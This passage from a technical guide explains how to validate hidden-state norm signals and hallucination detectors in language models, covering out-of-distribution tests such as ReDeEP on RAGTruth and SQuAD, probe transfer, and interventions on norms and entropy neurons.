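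### Repeat the test on other data

A signal that survives all these controls may still depend on one dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a real case much like the example of common and rare entities. They studied ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's attention and MLP activity, on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that models wrote from supplied material. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B:

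| Task | Responses with hallucinations | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 |

The detector did better on the pooled data than on any single task. A rule that flagged every response written from structured data, regardless of what it said, scored 0.71. The prompts for those responses contain JSON, and a probe on the model's last layer identified them perfectly. A detector can therefore score well on the whole dataset by recognising the format. A norm could do the same if JSON prompts produced hidden states with larger or smaller norms.

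Dubanowska and colleagues then tested detectors on data not used to train them. A simple probe that scored 0.80 on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The more complex detectors also fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. The researchers recommend comparing every detector with a simple probe and with a naive rule based on features of the dataset, and tuning it on one dataset before testing it on another.

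Methods that need no training should also be tested on new data without changing their settings. With LLaMA-3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset with settings chosen on Dolly, but 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. A norm signal's settings, including its layer, sign, threshold and cap, should likewise stay fixed when the data change.

A probe can fail to transfer even when there is a signal. In the Bielik study, a probe trained to recognise famous cities scored only 0.64 on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model. But the prompts for cities asked "What is" while those for people asked "Who is". When Brzezinka gave cities and writers the same wording, a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities in all four models. Probes trained on cities still scored lower on writers, at 0.82 to 0.98. It is therefore worth varying the subject and the template separately.

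### Change the norm

Interventions can test whether the norm affects confidence or is only correlated with it. Multiplying the whole final hidden state by a constant doesn't test this, because the final normalization cancels the change.

A more informative test adds a component to the final state in a direction that the unembedding ignores, which shrinks the logits as in the earlier toy model. A perpendicular component 10 per cent as long as the state shrinks them by only 0.5 per cent, and one half as long as the state shrinks them by about 11 per cent. In the Qwen3 model above, a component about half as long as the state would increase the state's norm by one standard deviation, so larger additions would soon take the state outside its usual range.

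Entropy should rise while the top token stays the same, and the effect should disappear when the rescaling denominator is held fixed. Adding a random vector of the same size is a useful control for direction but not for length, because it lengthens the state by about as much.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a test of this kind, in which removing some of the sparse-autoencoder features in these ignored directions changed output entropy much more than a random baseline did. The change shrank when the researchers froze the RMSNorm scale. Removing other features in the same directions had little effect, so we can't tell whether the model uses a direction just from its being in the ignored space.

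*INTRYGUE* (2026) replaced the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages, which consistently lowered the entropy of generated answers. Doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance to the layer would lower entropy this way. But entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, so a stricter control would use other neurons that add equally long vectors.

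These tests cover only the end of the model. To test a signal from the middle layers, one can change the length of the hidden state without changing its direction, then measure the output entropy. Vardhan and Teja used this design but measured loss and grammar instead of entropy. The result also depends on the model. In the Pythia models, small rotations damaged next-token prediction far more than scaling did, but in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation.

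An experiment that changes a state's norm should change it by as much as the differences that the signal relies on. Zhang and colleagues shrank long states to a tenth of their length, far more than the ordinary variation between inputs. Matching the gap that Cheang and colleagues reported at people's names would take a change of about 5 per cent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the same coefficient can move a state by different distances depending on how researchers normalise the vector they add. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) expresses the strength of each change as a fraction of the state's norm, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare.

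Tests should measure whether the complete answer changes, because a changed first token may not change the rest. Ruscio and Thompson could often make a model choose the correct first token by editing its final state, but most of the full answers were still wrong. In the Qwen3 study, a strong push towards refusal made all 30 wrong answers open with refusal-like words, but only about a third became refusals.

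A signal can also predict correctness without controlling it. In the study of Ouro-RLTT, adding directions derived from the probes to the hidden states did not consistently improve the model's answers. A probe applied to the reasoning up to the final answer line was still useful for selecting which answers to accept. Among the 70 per cent of questions that the probe scored highest, 92.6 per cent of the model's answers were correct, compared with 88.4 per cent when the questions were selected using simple features such as length and token confidence.
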